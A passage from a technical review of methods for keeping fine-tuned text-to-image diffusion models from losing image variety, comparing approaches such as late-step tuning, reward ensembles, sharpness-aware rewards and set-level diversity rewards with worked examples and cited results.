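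A developer who wants to preserve variety could instead set a minimum for it and keep the last checkpoint above that minimum. Ten images for each of 20 prompts are enough for a rough estimate of the average distance between images from different seeds. Generating these 200 images every ten rounds would add about 8% to the total, since each DDPO batch has 256. The developer can then use the same test set to choose a LoRA factor for the final checkpoint and see whether scaling or stopping gives more reward at the minimum variety.

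## Does it help to confine the tuning to the late denoising steps?

LoRA scaling shrinks the learned change by the same factor at every denoising step, but the early steps determine a picture's subject and layout, while the late ones add detail. If tuning affected only the late steps, foxes generated from different seeds should still differ in pose and background while all having the finish that the reward model scores highly.

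### Why layout comes first

Suppose a model can produce only two images, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and produces them equally often. Mix the first one with noise, so that $x_t=\alpha_t\mu_1+\sigma_t\epsilon$. The logarithm of the odds that $x_t$ came from $\mu_1$ rather than $\mu_2$ is then, on average,

$$\frac{\alpha_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 .$$

When this number is near zero, the noisy image fits both pictures, and denoising can still lead to either. At 5, the odds are about 150 to 1, and the outcome is nearly settled. The signal-to-noise ratio $\alpha_t^2/\sigma_t^2$ starts near zero and rises during denoising, so the outcome settles earlier when the two pictures differ more. For example, if moving a fox from left to right changes the picture by a squared distance of 1,000, the fox's position settles at a ratio of 0.01. If a different fur texture changes it by only 10, the texture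 settles much later, at a ratio of 1.

Jena and colleagues ran a one-dimensional version of this, with data in two narrow peaks at −1 and 1. When they repeatedly denoised a very noisy point, the results landed in both peaks, but when they started from a less noisy point, the results all landed in the nearer peak.

Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) provide the most direct evidence for real images in *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning*. They used DDPO to tune a small diffusion model that draws celebrity faces without a prompt. They then started 15 images with the tuned model and switched to the base model after 2 to 30 of the 40 steps. Even switching halfway through changed the final images little, so most of the effect of tuning came from the first half. Because the test measured how much each image changed rather than how much the images varied,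 it shows that the early steps have enough influence to cause collapse, but not that they do cause it.

### Truncating the gradient doesn't protect the early steps

DRaFT-$K$, the version of DRaFT that backpropagates through only the last $K$ denoising steps, looks like a way to tune the late steps alone. But the same weights $\theta$ act at every step, and the full gradient of the reward is a sum with one term per step:

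$$\frac{dr}{d\theta}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial\theta}.$$

The first factor includes the effect of $x_{t-1}$ through all the remaining steps, and the second holds $x_t$ fixed. DRaFT-$K$ keeps the terms for $t=1,\dots,K$ and drops the rest. The resulting update still changes $\theta$, which the early steps also use.

To measure how far this effect reaches, Clark and colleagues ran the base model at first and switched on the learned LoRA weights only for the last $M$ of 50 steps, with $M$ between 2 and 50. The images changed substantially only if the learned weights were active for at least 10 to 20 steps. They also tried the reverse, switching the learned weights off partway through, and found that early use mattered as well. Even with $K=1$, then, training changes what the model does throughout the denoising process.

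Confining the tuning to the late steps also doesn't prevent collapse. Jena and colleagues used $K=1$ for all their tuned models, including the one whose astronauts lost variety in pose and background, which are matters of layout. Truncation may even make collapse worse. In Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' comparison, last-step DRaFT kept less variety than full DRaFT at nearly the same HPSv2 score.

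The real benefit of truncation is easier optimization. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2, where the base model scores 0.270:

| Steps in the gradient ($K$) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 score | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.343 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

Clipping the very large gradients at high $K$ narrowed the gap but did not close it. For $K$ above 30, the gradients are also nearly at right angles to the gradient for $K=1$.

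### Starting the training partway through

Barceló and colleagues limit which steps take part in training at all. Their method, hierarchical reward fine-tuning (HRF), works like this:

1. Generate a clean image and pick a starting step, for example from steps 8–12, 18–22 or 28–32 out of 40, counting from pure noise.
2. Add noise to the image up to that step, several times over, with different noise each time.
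3. Denoise each noisy copy to the end and score the results.
4. Apply a DDPO update to the steps just taken.

All the copies come from one face, and if the starting step is late enough, they keep its layout, so the training compares different ways of finishing the same picture. A second version, HRF-D, automatically chooses the starting step with the largest rise in reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original image.

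HRF trains only the denoising steps from its starting step onward, but it can still change the earlier ones, as DRaFT-$K$ does, because all the steps share the same weights. Its training also isn't confined to late steps, since some of the aesthetic-score training started just three to seven steps after pure noise.

The table gives the average reward and the Vendi score, computed from CLIP features of 2,142 images. The model takes no prompt, so all differences between images come from the seed.

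| Trained reward | Measure | Base model | DDPO | HRF | HRF-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | Reward (higher is better) | 5.11 | 5.55 | 5.18 | 5.41 |
| | Vendi score | 10.3 | 4.6 | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| Small files | File size (lower is better) | 17.3 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| | Vendi score | 10.3 | 13.0 | 11.9 | 12.8 |
| Large files | File size (higher is better) | 17.3 | 21.6 | 23.8 | 38.8 |
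| | Vendi score | 10.3 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 10.3 |

The aesthetic-score result is hard to interpret because the models reached different rewards. HRF made only 16% of DDPO's gain, so we would expect it to keep its variety. HRF-D made 68% of the gain and lost 13% as much variety as DDPO. In the fox example, though, just raising the KL weight from 0.1 to 0.3 keeps 62% of the gain with only about a quarter of the loss. DDPO might also have kept much of its variety if Barceló and colleagues had stopped it at an aesthetic score of 5.41.

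When the reward favored small files, DDPO and HRF-D reached the same file size and nearly the same Vendi score. Both were more varied than the base model by this measure, so there was no collapse to prevent. The strongest result came from rewarding large files, where both versions of HRF beat DDPO on both reward and variety. But these results come from one small model of faces, and file size is very different from human taste.

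Barceló and colleagues also varied the starting steps and found that the best choice depends on the reward. Later steps worked better for the aesthetic score, while earlier ones worked better for the two file-size rewards.

### Handing the early steps back to the base model

A more reliable way to protect the early steps is to keep the tuned weights out of them when generating images. Jena and colleagues do this with annealed importance guidance (AIG). At each denoising step, the program runs both networks on the same noisy image and blends their predictions:

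$$\gamma(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t,t,c)+\big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c),\qquad \gamma(t)=1-\Big(\frac{T-t}{T}\Big)^{p}.$$

At the start, $t=T$ and $\gamma=1$, so only the base model counts. By the end, $\gamma=0$ and only the tuned model counts. The exponent $p$ sets how long the base model stays in charge. The table shows the weight of the tuned model:

| Share of denoising completed | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | $p=5$ |
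|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

AIG takes its name from annealed importance sampling, a statistical method that moves from an easy distribution to a difficult one through a series of mixtures of the form $p_{\text{base}}^{\gamma}\,p_\theta^{1-\gamma}$. AIG borrows the mixtures and uses the blended prediction in the ordinary sampler. This guarantees nothing about the distribution of the finished images, so the evidence for AIG has to come from experiments.

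Using the base model for the early steps and an already collapsed tuned model for the rest is a fairly direct test of whether collapse depends on the early steps. The astronauts again had different poses and backgrounds, and they kept the tuned model's polished style. The collapse in layout therefore depended on using the tuned weights early, even though the training gradient had passed through only the last step.

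AIG also uses less of the tuned model overall, which by itself could restore variety. LoRA scaling is a useful control because AIG with $p=2$ gives the tuned model an average weight of one third, about the same as scaling the LoRA by 0.33 at every step. Jena and colleagues found a better trade-off between reward and variety with AIG than with LoRA scaling, though the lead was smaller for models trained on HPSv2. This suggests that the timing of the tuned weights matters as well as their strength. They did not try a reversed schedule, with the tuned model first and the base model last, which would be an even better control.

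Liu and colleagues object that methods like AIG rely on hand-tuned settings and do not prevent the collapse during training. Both points are true, but the hand-tuning is less of a problem than it sounds because a user can change $p$ from one image to the next without retraining. Blending two predictions also doubles the number of network passes per image.

### Are the late steps the right ones to tune?

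AIG gives the tuned model full control at the end, and Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, argue that this is where a reward does the most damage. Once the structure of the picture is settled, they say, the reward can only exaggerate local details, which leads to overfitting. Their method, stage-guided per-step optimization (SGPO), divides the denoising process into three stages and replaces DDPO's single reward with a different one for each stage:

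- **Early:** the squared distance from the starting noise, $\|x_t-x_T\|^2$, multiplied by a weight that grows with the signal-to-noise ratio. This encourages the model to leave the noise quickly, and human preference plays no part yet.
- **Middle:** the preference reward, plus a bonus for changing the predicted clean image from one step to the next. The program multiplies the size of the change by how much it improves the match with the prompt, so the bonus turns into a penalty if the match gets worse.
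- **Late:** a penalty on the squared distance between the predicted clean image and the base model's image for the same prompt.

The early stage ends when the signal-to-noise ratio curve straightens, and the middle stage ends when the match with the prompt stops fluctuating from step to step.

Yan and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods, each until the aesthetic score was close to 6.0, so this comparison is better controlled than the one for HRF. DPOK is the policy gradient method with a KL penalty described in an earlier section.

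| Method | Aesthetic score | PickScore | LPIPS variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.51 | 21.29 | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 20.99 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 21.12 | 0.643 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 21.56 | 0.653 |

SGPO kept clearly more variety than DDPO, but hardly more than DPOK. Its main advantage over DPOK was in PickScore, which was not the training reward here. These results are better evidence that SGPO reduces reward hacking than that it preserves variety.

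The ablation is also weak evidence that the stages themselves preserve variety. It used PickScore as the reward and measured variety with the Inception score, which mixes quality with variety because it rises when a classifier confidently sorts the images into many different classes. The score was 21.9 without the stage rewards, 22.6 with only the middle-stage reward, and 23.9 with all three. But a version with a fixed exploration bonus at every stage also scored 22.6. Adding the late penalty to the middle-stage reward lowered the score from 22.6 to 22.2, while adding it to the early and middle rewards together raised the score from 23.5 to 23.9. It is hard to tell what the late penalty does for variety from such small and inconsistent differences, but it improved the match with the prompt in both cases.

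### What the late steps can't change

Jena and colleagues' lemma still applies when tuning affects only the late steps, but it applies to each half-finished image separately. With enough training and no penalty, the model always completes a given half-finished image in the way that earns the highest reward. The images therefore keep their variety in layout but lose variety in their details.

Whether it helps to tune only the late steps depends on how much the early steps affect the reward. Suppose the early steps decide whether a fox sits or stands, with equal probability, and an oil painting scores 6.00 if the fox sits and 5.95 if it stands. Tuning every step eventually produces only sitting foxes. Tuning only the late steps produces oil paintings of both poses, with an average score of 5.975, so keeping both lowers the average by only 0.025.

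Suppose instead that the early steps decide between a painting (30%) and a photograph or cartoon (70%), as in the earlier fox example. The late steps can raise the reward most by turning every photograph into a cartoon and every watercolour into an oil painting. The average reward is then 5.44, and the effective number of kinds is 1.8. The tilted distribution with a KL weight of about 0.7 has the same average reward but 4.0 effective kinds. Confining the tuning limits the loss of variety here but gives a poor trade-off, because the model can raise the reward only by changing details.

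Tuning only the late steps may not help when the reward is for counting. If the prompt asks for three foxes and the base model draws three only 30% of the time, adding texture won't produce the missing foxes. Jena and colleagues acknowledge this limit. AIG relies on the assumption that every kind of image the base model makes has a high-scoring version nearby, which is usually true for style but often false for the number, position or attributes of objects. They report much better image quality but no significant improvement in the match with the prompt. That result doesn't isolate the role of the early steps, however, because by CLIP's measure the fully tuned model matched the prompts less well than the base model did, so it had no improvement for AIG to pass on.

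Yan and colleagues show examples in which SGPO follows instructions about count, colour and position better than other methods, although it applies its preference reward only in the middle stage of denoising. Perhaps the number of objects is not yet fixed at that stage, or perhaps training there also affects the early steps because all steps share the same weights.

A compromise is to weaken the tuning in the early steps without removing it. Kang and colleagues do this with a discounted reward, and the later DiverseGRPO does it with a stronger KL penalty on those steps. Liu and colleagues instead add random noise to the prompt's vectors during training, mostly in the early steps, to encourage different layouts while leaving the model free to learn better ones.

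## Do several reward models prevent collapse better than one?

Most of the methods so far limit how far, how long or at which denoising steps a reward can change the generator. They leave the reward itself unchanged, so any training method can still exploit its flaws. In *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present TailorPO, which makes two versions of the next denoising step from the same half-finished image and trains the generator to prefer the better one. When they rewarded small files, TailorPO produced blank backgrounds, just as DDPO had. They suggest a better reward model as one remedy. Another possibility is to use several reward models at once, since a picture that exploits a flaw in one may not score well on the others.

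### Four ways to combine rewards

A developer can train several copies of one reward model, with different random starting weights or different parts of the data, and average their scores. This cancels errors that the copies don't share. If each copy's error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the errors of any two copies have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ copies has an error with variance

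$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\Big).$$

Averaging the scores of four copies of a reward model halves the standard deviation of the error if the copies' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four copies reduce it by only 21%, and even a thousand reduce it by about 29%.

Taking the lowest score instead of the average protects better against a picture that only one copy of the reward model overrates. Suppose four copies each give an ordinary good fox 5.5, while a fox with a strange texture gets 9.0 from one copy and 4.5 from the other three. The strange fox ranks above the ordinary one by average score (5.6) but below it by lowest score (4.5). Such disagreement also shows where the reward is uncertain, and the GARDO method uses an estimate of reward uncertainty. Neither the average nor the minimum helps with a mistake that all the copies share, such as overrating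 saturated colours because of their common training data.

A weighted sum of *different* rewards instead guards against a single reward not measuring a quality people care about. For example, the aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, but PickScore does. The weights also have to correct for scale. HPSv2 scores are around 0.3 and aesthetic scores around 6, so without rescaling, the HPSv2 score would always be the lower of the two.

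The fourth approach is to tune a separate LoRA on each reward and merge the learned changes afterwards, so the developer doesn't have to choose the reward weights before training.

### A combined reward still has a best picture

A fixed average, minimum or weighted sum of several rewards gives each picture one number, so it is still a single reward. By Jena and colleagues' lemma, the optimum without a penalty keeps only the picture with the highest combined score. Combining rewards may change which picture this is, and may replace a hacked picture with a good one, but it doesn't by itself preserve variety.

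It can help indirectly if a KL penalty keeps training from reaching that extreme. Suppose the base model makes a very large number of different fox pictures, all equally likely and equally good, so that only the reward model's errors separate their scores. If the errors are Gaussian, the tilted distribution for KL weight $\beta$ keeps this share of the effective number of pictures:

$$e^{-\sigma^2/2\beta^2}.$$

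With one reward model that has an error of 0.1, and a KL weight of 0.05, the tuned model keeps 14% of the base model's variety. Averaging four copies of the reward model raises this to 61% if their errors are independent, and to 29% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging helps because it shrinks score differences that don't reflect quality. Without the KL penalty, one picture still has the highest average score, whether the ensemble has four copies or a hundred.

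Different rewards can also cancel real differences in taste. Suppose reward A gives photographs 6.0 and oil paintings 5.0, reward B does the reverse, and both give watercolours 5.3. For simplicity, assume each kind is a single picture and the base model draws all three equally often.

| | A alone | Equal weights | 0.6 A + 0.4 B | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
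| Oil painting | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Watercolour | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Optimum without a penalty | Photograph | Photograph and oil in any proportion | Photograph | Watercolour |
| Effective number of kinds, KL weight 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Without a penalty, maximising the weighted sum can keep both rewards' favourites only if they tie exactly. Even then, nothing fixes their proportions, and training can drift toward one of them, as Sinha and colleagues found for tied outcomes. A small change in the weights breaks the tie, and a compromise with a higher weighted sum displaces both favourites. For example, if both rewards gave watercolours 5.6, the equal-weight optimum would contain only watercolours, although neither reward ranks them first. Maximising the minimum of the rewards favours compromises even more strongly.

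With the penalty, the weighted sum prevents collapse better than either reward alone. Reward A separates photographs from oil paintings by one point, while the 0.6/0.4 mixture separates them by only 0.2, so the penalty can keep some of both styles. This works only where the rewards disagree. If both gave photographs 6.0 and oil paintings 5.0, any weighted average would leave the gap at one point, and simply adding the two scores would double it.

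### Dropout as a cheap ensemble

Clark and colleagues tried something close to an ensemble that needs no extra reward models. They applied dropout to the aesthetic predictor, randomly switching off parts of the network so that each score came from a slightly different version of it. They were hoping to keep more variety, but the generator still collapsed at a dropout rate of 0.95, where each affected unit is off 95% of the time.

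A short calculation suggests why such a high rate made so little difference. Suppose the predictor is a linear function $\sum_i w_i z_i$ of the image's CLIP features $z_i$. Dropout keeps each feature with probability $1-p$ and, in its usual form, divides the ones it keeps by $1-p$ to preserve the overall scale. The average score over all the random choices is then

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(1-p)\,z_i}{1-p}=\sum_i w_i z_i ,$$

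which is exactly the original score. If the dropout acted only on this linear part, it made training noisier but left the objective unchanged, so there was no new reward for the generator to satisfy. The result therefore says little about an ensemble of reward models trained separately, whose average can differ from each member's score.

### Weighted sums in DRaFT

For their showcase model, Clark and colleagues combined PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score with weights of 10, 2 and 0.05. They chose these weights by trying a few settings and looking at the images, because the gradients of the three rewards differ widely in size. The aesthetic score still matters at a weight of 0.05. Two extra aesthetic points add 0.1 to the total, while the HPSv2 gain of about 0.08 that they reached when training on HPSv2 alone would add 0.17.

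The combined reward made images match some prompts better. For "a raccoon washing dishes", the tuned model almost always drew what the prompt asked for, while the base model did so less than half the time. But the tuned model also added elaborate detail when a prompt called for a simple drawing. Combining rewards can't correct a preference they share, and PickScore and HPSv2 probably share some. Clark and colleagues scaled down the tuned model's LoRA afterwards, so they did not find the combined reward sufficient by itself.

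### Joint training with a critic

Liang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of joint training. Their critic, a copy of the generator that predicts the final reward from half-finished images, can predict several rewards at once. The rewards share most of the network, but each has its own small output layer (a head) with its own scale and offset, to keep a reward with large values from dominating the predictions.

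They trained on three rewards with equal weights:

- CLIP, for the match between image and prompt.
- HPSv2.1, a newer version of HPSv2, for human preference.
- GenEval, for the right objects in the right number and colours.

Each round drew prompts in equal proportions from three sets, one per reward. The table compares the jointly trained model with models trained on one reward each. All models trained for 300 rounds. In the "One reward each" rows, every number comes from a different model.

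| Generator | Training | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Base model | 0.225 | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| | One reward each | 0.343 | 0.391 | 0.639 |
| | All three jointly | 0.290 | 0.344 | 0.499 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base model | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.201 |
| | One reward each | 0.303 | 0.364 | 0.976 |
| | All three jointly | 0.277 | 0.313 | 0.924 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, joint training achieved 55% to 78% of the gain from training on each reward alone. On the larger model, it achieved 66% to 93%. The separate heads helped, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one shared head reached only 0.424 on GenEval and 0.314 on HPSv2.1.

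The evidence on hacking comes from a visual comparison of training with one reward and with two. The missing backgrounds described earlier appeared soon after training on GenEval alone began. When Liang and colleagues added HPSv2.1, the model kept the right objects and drew richer, more natural scenes. This is expected, because HPSv2.1 is a human-preference model and scores the background, which GenEval ignores. They report that joint training delayed the hacking and made it milder. The shortcuts could still take over with enough training, so they also recommend early stopping.

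Part of the benefit may come from weaker optimization. In the three-reward runs, each reward's own prompts made up only a third of the training data, and every score ended lower than with single-reward training. Joint training should therefore be compared with single-reward training at similar rewards, as Liang and colleagues did when they judged the KL penalty. The Stable Diffusion 3.5 result is encouraging on this point because the model kept 93% of the GenEval gain while improving on the other two rewards.

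It is also unclear how the rewards limit one another in this set-up. The training program labels each prompt with a reward type, and GenEval can only score prompts that come with a list of required objects. If each picture gets a score only from its own prompt's reward, the rewards interact only because all the prompts train the same weights. In that case, the optimum for a GenEval prompt would be the same as with GenEval alone, and the other rewards would only make it harder for the network to reach.

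Richer backgrounds also don't show that images vary across seeds, since GenEval and HPSv2.1 both score images one at a time. Testing for collapse would require comparing images from many seeds per prompt at matched rewards.

### Merging the weights after training

Clark and colleagues tuned one LoRA on PickScore and another on HPSv2, then scaled them by factors $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1 and added them together. With the starting noise fixed, the pictures shifted smoothly from one style to the other as the factors changed. When both LoRAs were active, the pictures mixed the two styles and were more saturated and detailed than the base model's. The merged model needs no further training and runs as fast as a single model.

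In the ideal case used earlier for LoRA scaling, merging gives the same result as training on a weighted sum. If the network responds linearly to the learned changes, the merged model predicts

$$\epsilon_{\text{base}}+a\,(\epsilon_A-\epsilon_{\text{base}})+b\,(\epsilon_B-\epsilon_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$ are the predictions of the two tuned models. If both models follow the tilted distribution for the same KL weight $\beta$, the merged model samples approximately from

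$$p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{(a\,r_A(x)+b\,r_B(x))/\beta}.$$

With $a=b=0.5$, this is the equal-weights column of the two-reward example. Merging at fixed factors therefore has the same limits as a weighted sum, including a tendency to produce a compromise between the rewards.

But a developer can also change the factors from one picture to the next. If half the seeds use the LoRA for reward A and the other half use the LoRA for reward B, the example produces photographs and oil paintings equally often. This doesn't require an exact tie, so it still works if watercolours score 5.6 on both rewards. Several rewards then preserve variety because the developer keeps them separate. However, this only adds variety where the rewards differ. If each LoRA has collapsed, a user who asks for ten pictures of a fox gets five copies of one photograph and five of one oil painting. Clark and colleagues' smooth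 transitions show that changing the factors can vary the style, but they didn't vary the seed, so their results don't show how much variety remains at any one setting.

### Making one reward model harder to fool

Training or running several reward models is expensive. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, try to get similar protection from one. They argue that the generator exploits sharp peaks in the reward, where a tiny change to the pixels raises the score without improving the picture. Their method, RSA-FT, works with direct reward backpropagation and replaces each score by an estimate of the lowest score nearby:

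1. Generate a picture and compute the gradient of its reward.
2. Find the small change to the picture that lowers the reward fastest.
3. Find the small change to the *generator's* weights that lowers the reward fastest.
4. Apply both changes, score the result, and use its gradient to update the original weights.

Both changes have a length of 0.01 in most experiments. The reward model's own weights stay fixed. Like the lowest-score rule for an ensemble, the method takes a minimum, but over slightly altered pictures rather than several reward models. It can remove a narrow peak in the reward, but it can't correct a reward model's broad preference for the wrong thing.

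To test their explanation, Kim and Sim tracked the sharpness of HPSv2 while tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on it. As sharpness rose, PickScore tended to fall (correlation −0.80), and so did ImageReward (−0.67). Anything else that grew steadily during training could also produce these correlations.

The tuning results are stronger evidence. RSA-FT raised AlignProp, the method similar to DRaFT, from 24.9 to 32.0 on HPSv2.1, from 20.2 to 21.5 on PickScore and from 0.03 to 0.53 on ImageReward. The trained reward and the two outside rewards all improved, so RSA-FT did not simply slow the training down. But AlignProp was a weak baseline, since it had barely improved on the base model's HPSv2.1 of 23.6. The gains for ReFL and the low-variance version of DRaFT were much smaller.

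Kim and Sim also combined flattening with several rewards, using the same weights as DRaFT's showcase model. The table gives scores on ImageReward, which was not used in training. DRTune, another direct backpropagation method, computes gradients at a tenth of the denoising steps, spread evenly over the process.

| Trained rewards | Method | Without flattening | With flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
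| HPSv2 and PickScore | ReFL | 1.197 | 1.207 |
| | DRTune | 1.217 | 1.259 |
| HPSv2, PickScore and aesthetic | ReFL | 1.198 | 1.226 |
| | DRTune | 1.192 | 1.268 |

Without flattening, the third reward made almost no difference to ReFL and slightly lowered DRTune's score. Flattening helped in all four cases, but the gains are small, and it is hard to tell how reliable they are without a spread over repeated runs. The aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so one wouldn't expect it to raise the ImageReward score much.

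Flattening brought ReFL closer to the base model, lowering its FID relative to that model from 76 to 49, but moved DRTune further away, from 89 to 93. These figures don't measure the spread across seeds. There is little reason to expect flattening to preserve that spread, because it compares each picture only with nearly identical ones. Two pictures of a fox in different poses differ by far more than 0.01, so they can keep different scores after flattening, and tuning still favors the higher-scoring one.

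## What happens when variety itself is rewarded?

Jena and colleagues' lemma applies to any reward that gives each picture a fixed score, including a combined or flattened reward. It doesn't apply to a set-level reward, which scores a group of pictures together, so the score of a fox picture depends on the other fox pictures in the group.

A developer can build such a reward in five steps:

1. Generate a group of $G$ images for one prompt from different seeds.
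2. Pass each image through a feature network $E$, such as DreamSim or CLIP.
3. Measure how dissimilar each pair is, for example by the squared distance $d_{ij}=\|E(x_i)-E(x_j)\|^2$.
4. Average over all pairs to get the diversity $D$ of the group.
5. Multiply by a weight $\lambda$ and add the result to the ordinary reward.

### Which image gets the credit?

A policy gradient needs a score for each image, but $D$ is a single value for the whole group. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) computes one reward per minibatch and applies it to every sample in that minibatch.

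Suppose a group contains three nearly identical foxes and one different fox. The three similar ones are 0.1 apart and each has a reward of 0.8. The different one is 0.6 from each of them and has a reward of 0.6. The average distance over the six pairs is 0.35. If every image gets this average as a bonus, the different fox gains nothing relative to the others. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each image's score, so the shared bonus cancels. With DDPO's running average it doesn't cancel, but the bonus makes every image in an unusually varied group more probable, including the near-copies. The different images gain an advantage only over many groups.

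The solution is to credit each image with its own average distance from the others:

$$d_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d_{ij}.$$

| | Reward | Average distance | Total, weight 0.5 | Total, weight 0.6 | Total, weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each similar fox | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Different fox | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The different fox gives up 0.2 points of reward and gains 0.33 in distance, so training favours it only if the weight exceeds 0.6.

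*Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead credits each image with the amount by which the group's score falls when that image is removed. For the average pairwise distance, this is equivalent. Removing the different fox lowers the score from 0.35 to 0.10, a contribution of 0.25, and removing a similar one raises it to 0.43, a contribution of −0.08. The gap between the two contributions is again 0.33. This method is more general because it works for any score defined on a set of images.

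Direct reward backpropagation doesn't have this problem. The gradient of $D$ already shows how a change to each image would affect the group's score.

### What the optimum looks like

Training with $\lambda d_i$ added to each image's reward maximizes the average reward plus $\lambda/2$ times the average distance between two random images. The factor is one half because each pair's distance counts twice, once for each image in the pair.

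In the earlier example with four kinds of fox, suppose that pictures of different kinds are at distance 1 and pictures of the same kind at distance 0. If kind $k$ has probability $p_k$ and reward $r_k$, the objective is

$$\sum_k p_k r_k+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big).$$

At the optimum, $r_k-\lambda p_k$ is the same for every kind the model still draws. With a weight of 2, the model draws 54% oil paintings, 29% watercolours, 14% cartoons and 4% photographs. The average reward is 5.71 and the effective number of kinds is 3.0, the same as with a KL weight of 0.3. But here the proportions depend only on the rewards, so there is no extra penalty for drawing a kind that the base model rarely draws.

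A small diversity weight doesn't prevent collapse. With a weight of 1, only oil paintings (75%) and watercolours (25%) remain, and at 0.5 or below only oil paintings do.

The average squared distance can also be a poor target when images differ by degree. Suppose foxes vary only in brightness, from 0 to 1. If they are spread evenly, the average squared difference is 1/6. If half are completely dark and half completely bright, it is 1/2. The generator can therefore triple its diversity score by producing only the two extremes.

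### DRaFT's failed attempt

Clark and colleagues added a dissimilarity term to DRaFT in 2023, after dropout in the reward model had failed to prevent collapse. To save computation, they compared each image in a minibatch with only one other, pairing the first with the last, the second with the second-to-last and so on. They measured each pair's dissimilarity by Euclidean distance or LPIPS, but neither measure worked satisfactorily. A large weight on LPIPS made the images in a minibatch less alike, but it lowered the aesthetic score and produced overly stylized pictures.

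The images in a pair could differ in prompt as well as seed. If each image's prompt was chosen at random from the 45 animal names, only about one pair in 45 had the same prompt. The term therefore mostly rewarded differences between animals, such as a cat and a dog, and a model could satisfy it by drawing the same very distinctive cat for every seed and doing likewise for dogs. This makes the experiment a poor test of whether a diversity reward can preserve variety across seeds.

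The stylized images are a more useful result because they show how a generator increases a crude distance. Exaggerating texture is an easy way to raise LPIPS. Euclidean distance has a similar shortcut, since two pixels differ most when one is black and the other white. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues rewarded images for being far from rotated copies of themselves, and the model made stylized black-and-white pictures.

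### Variety measured against reference images

Miao and colleagues guard against such shortcuts by comparing the generated images with real ones. Their most successful reward is based on the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical measure of how far apart two distributions are. For $M$ generated images $x_i$ and $N$ reference images $y_j$, it is

$$-\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{2}{MN}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)+\text{constant},$$

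where $k$ measures the similarity of two images' features. The first term favours generated images that differ from each other, and the second favours images that resemble the references. A strange texture may help with the first term, but it costs the model on the second.

They used a policy gradient to tune a generator of small ImageNet pictures, in groups of five images and with about 50 reference photographs for each kind of object. The paper's supplement gives results at four guidance strengths. Recall here is the share of real photographs that the generated images cover, and precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones.

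| Guidance strength | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.1 | 59.6 | 74.2 | 74.8 |
| 2 | 46.0 | 49.3 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| 3 | 40.4 | 49.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 |
| 4 | 36.2 | 47.7 | 83.0 | 83.3 |

Tuning raised recall at every guidance strength, with little change in precision. Weakening the guidance also increases variety, but the tuned model at strength 3 has higher recall and precision than the untuned model at strength 2, so weaker guidance alone could not have produced the same improvement.

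The largest gain, at strength 4, is doubtful. The recall and precision after tuning (47.66 and 83.26) match, to two decimal places, those from another experiment, in which Miao and colleagues picked the most varied five of every ten images from an untuned model. One of the tables probably contains a copying error.

They also tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw faces with a balanced mix of attributes, for example with and without glasses, using 25 reference photographs of each. The references determine which differences count and in what proportion. This is useful for correcting a known bias, but a developer would need suitable references for every kind of prompt. In all these experiments the diversity reward was the only reward, so they don't show whether it can preserve variety when combined with a reward model that favours one picture.

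### DRIFT's three changes to GRPO

Liu and colleagues tested this in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, first released in January 2026. Their method, DRIFT (diversity-incentivized reinforcement fine-tuning), makes three changes to GRPO.

**Sampling.** The program generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on the half that are most alike in DreamSim features. The four foxes suggest how training on similar images can protect variety. GRPO would make the different fox less likely because its reward is below the group's average. If the program leaves that fox out, the other three have equal rewards, so training on them doesn't change the model. But the program would also leave out the different fox if its reward were higher than the others', so the model couldn't learn from it.

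During training, DRIFT adds random noise to the prompt's vectors. At the first denoising step, the noise replaces the vectors completely and is rescaled to have the usual mean and spread. It then shrinks and disappears 60% of the way through. Adding the same noise only when generating images after training brought no noticeable gain.

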